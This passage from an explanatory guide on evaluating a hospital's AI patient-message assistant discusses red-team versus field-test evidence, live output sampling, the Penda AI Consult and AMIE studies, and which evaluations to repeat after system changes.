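A failure that red teaming finds easily may be too rare to appear in a field test. Suppose a red team gets an application to recommend a dangerous dose in 30 of 100 attempts, but only one patient in 10,000 writes that kind of message. The failure would then affect about three in every 100,000 messages. A field test with 200 messages would have less than a 1% chance of encountering it, so its absence there would be no reason to ignore the red team's finding. The red team's 30% doesn't measure how often patients would be at risk, however. Field tests are better at revealing common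 problems, such as replies that people misunderstand.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Assessors annotated the dialogues, and testers completed questionnaires about their experience. NIST (2025) combined this evidence in "measurement trees", which summarise many measurements while keeping the individual measurements visible. The pilot demonstrates the method but is too small to establish how well such results predict outcomes. Testers in an artificial scenario may also behave differently from people with a real need, much as AMIE's actors gave higher ratings than its patients.

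### Sampling live outputs

After release, the hospital should have clinicians rate a random sample of live drafts, using the same rubric as the expert study. Suppose they rate 50 drafts a week, at a cost of $1,000. If the approval rate falls from 90% to 80%, comparing four weeks of ratings with an equally large earlier sample gives about an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall to 85%, the same chance of detection would take about 14 weeks of ratings.

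The LLM judge can rate every draft and flag problems sooner, but a change in its scores may come from its own errors. The hospital can also send clinicians extra drafts that drew complaints or low judge scores, to find new kinds of failure. It should keep these drafts separate from the random sample or weight them by their known selection probabilities.

Penda's experience shows why several signals are useful. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 12.5% of AI Consult's responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. These ratings miss any mistake that the clinician does not recognise, and the clinicians who respond may not be typical.

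The tool's alerts helped identify treatment errors but not investigation errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment and in 34% of those that ended with green. For investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Penda could therefore use red treatment alerts to find visits worth reviewing, but a green signal did not guarantee good care.

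Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. Two reports concerned deaths, one in each group. The tool generated relevant red alerts in both cases. The clinician without access could not see them, and it is unclear whether the other clinician did. Rating the alerts alone would not have shown whether clinicians saw them.

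### What to repeat after a change

A change can undermine some evidence and leave the rest intact. The table gives a reasonable starting point for the hospital.

| What changes | What to repeat | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines of the assistant's prompt | The regression suite and the judge's comparison of versions, then a new expert sample before making another final claim | The judge's error rates, if a small check finds no shift |
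| The model behind the assistant | All automatic tests, the judge's validation and the expert study, plus a field test if the replies read differently | The test messages and the rubric |
| The judge's prompt or model | The judge's validation and its scores on saved drafts | Results based on expert labels alone |
| The patients or their questions | The judge's validation, the expert study and a field test with the new group | Results for the original group |
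| How staff use the drafts | A field test or trial | Ratings of the drafts themselves |

The hospital can test a new judge without taking up more clinician time by running it on drafts that clinicians have already rated, provided nobody used those ratings to tune the judge. A new version of the assistant can first run in shadow mode, where it drafts replies to live messages but only the raters see them. Penda used this mode to record which alerts clinicians without AI Consult would have received.

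AMIE shows how easily a system can change after the evidence for it is collected. Its study with actors tested a specially trained version of Google's PaLM 2, but the clinic study began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and no medical fine-tuning. After 50 patients, the researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays, expecting little loss of quality. With about 50 patients per model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in diagnostic accuracy only if the fall was at least as large as one from 90% to 68%.

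A change in how staff use the drafts is the easiest to overlook, because every test of the assistant itself still gives the same result. Suppose the hospital starts sending routine replies without review. If 10% of those drafts are unacceptable and clinicians had been catching 60% of the unacceptable ones, the share of routine replies that are unacceptable when sent would rise from 4% to 10%.
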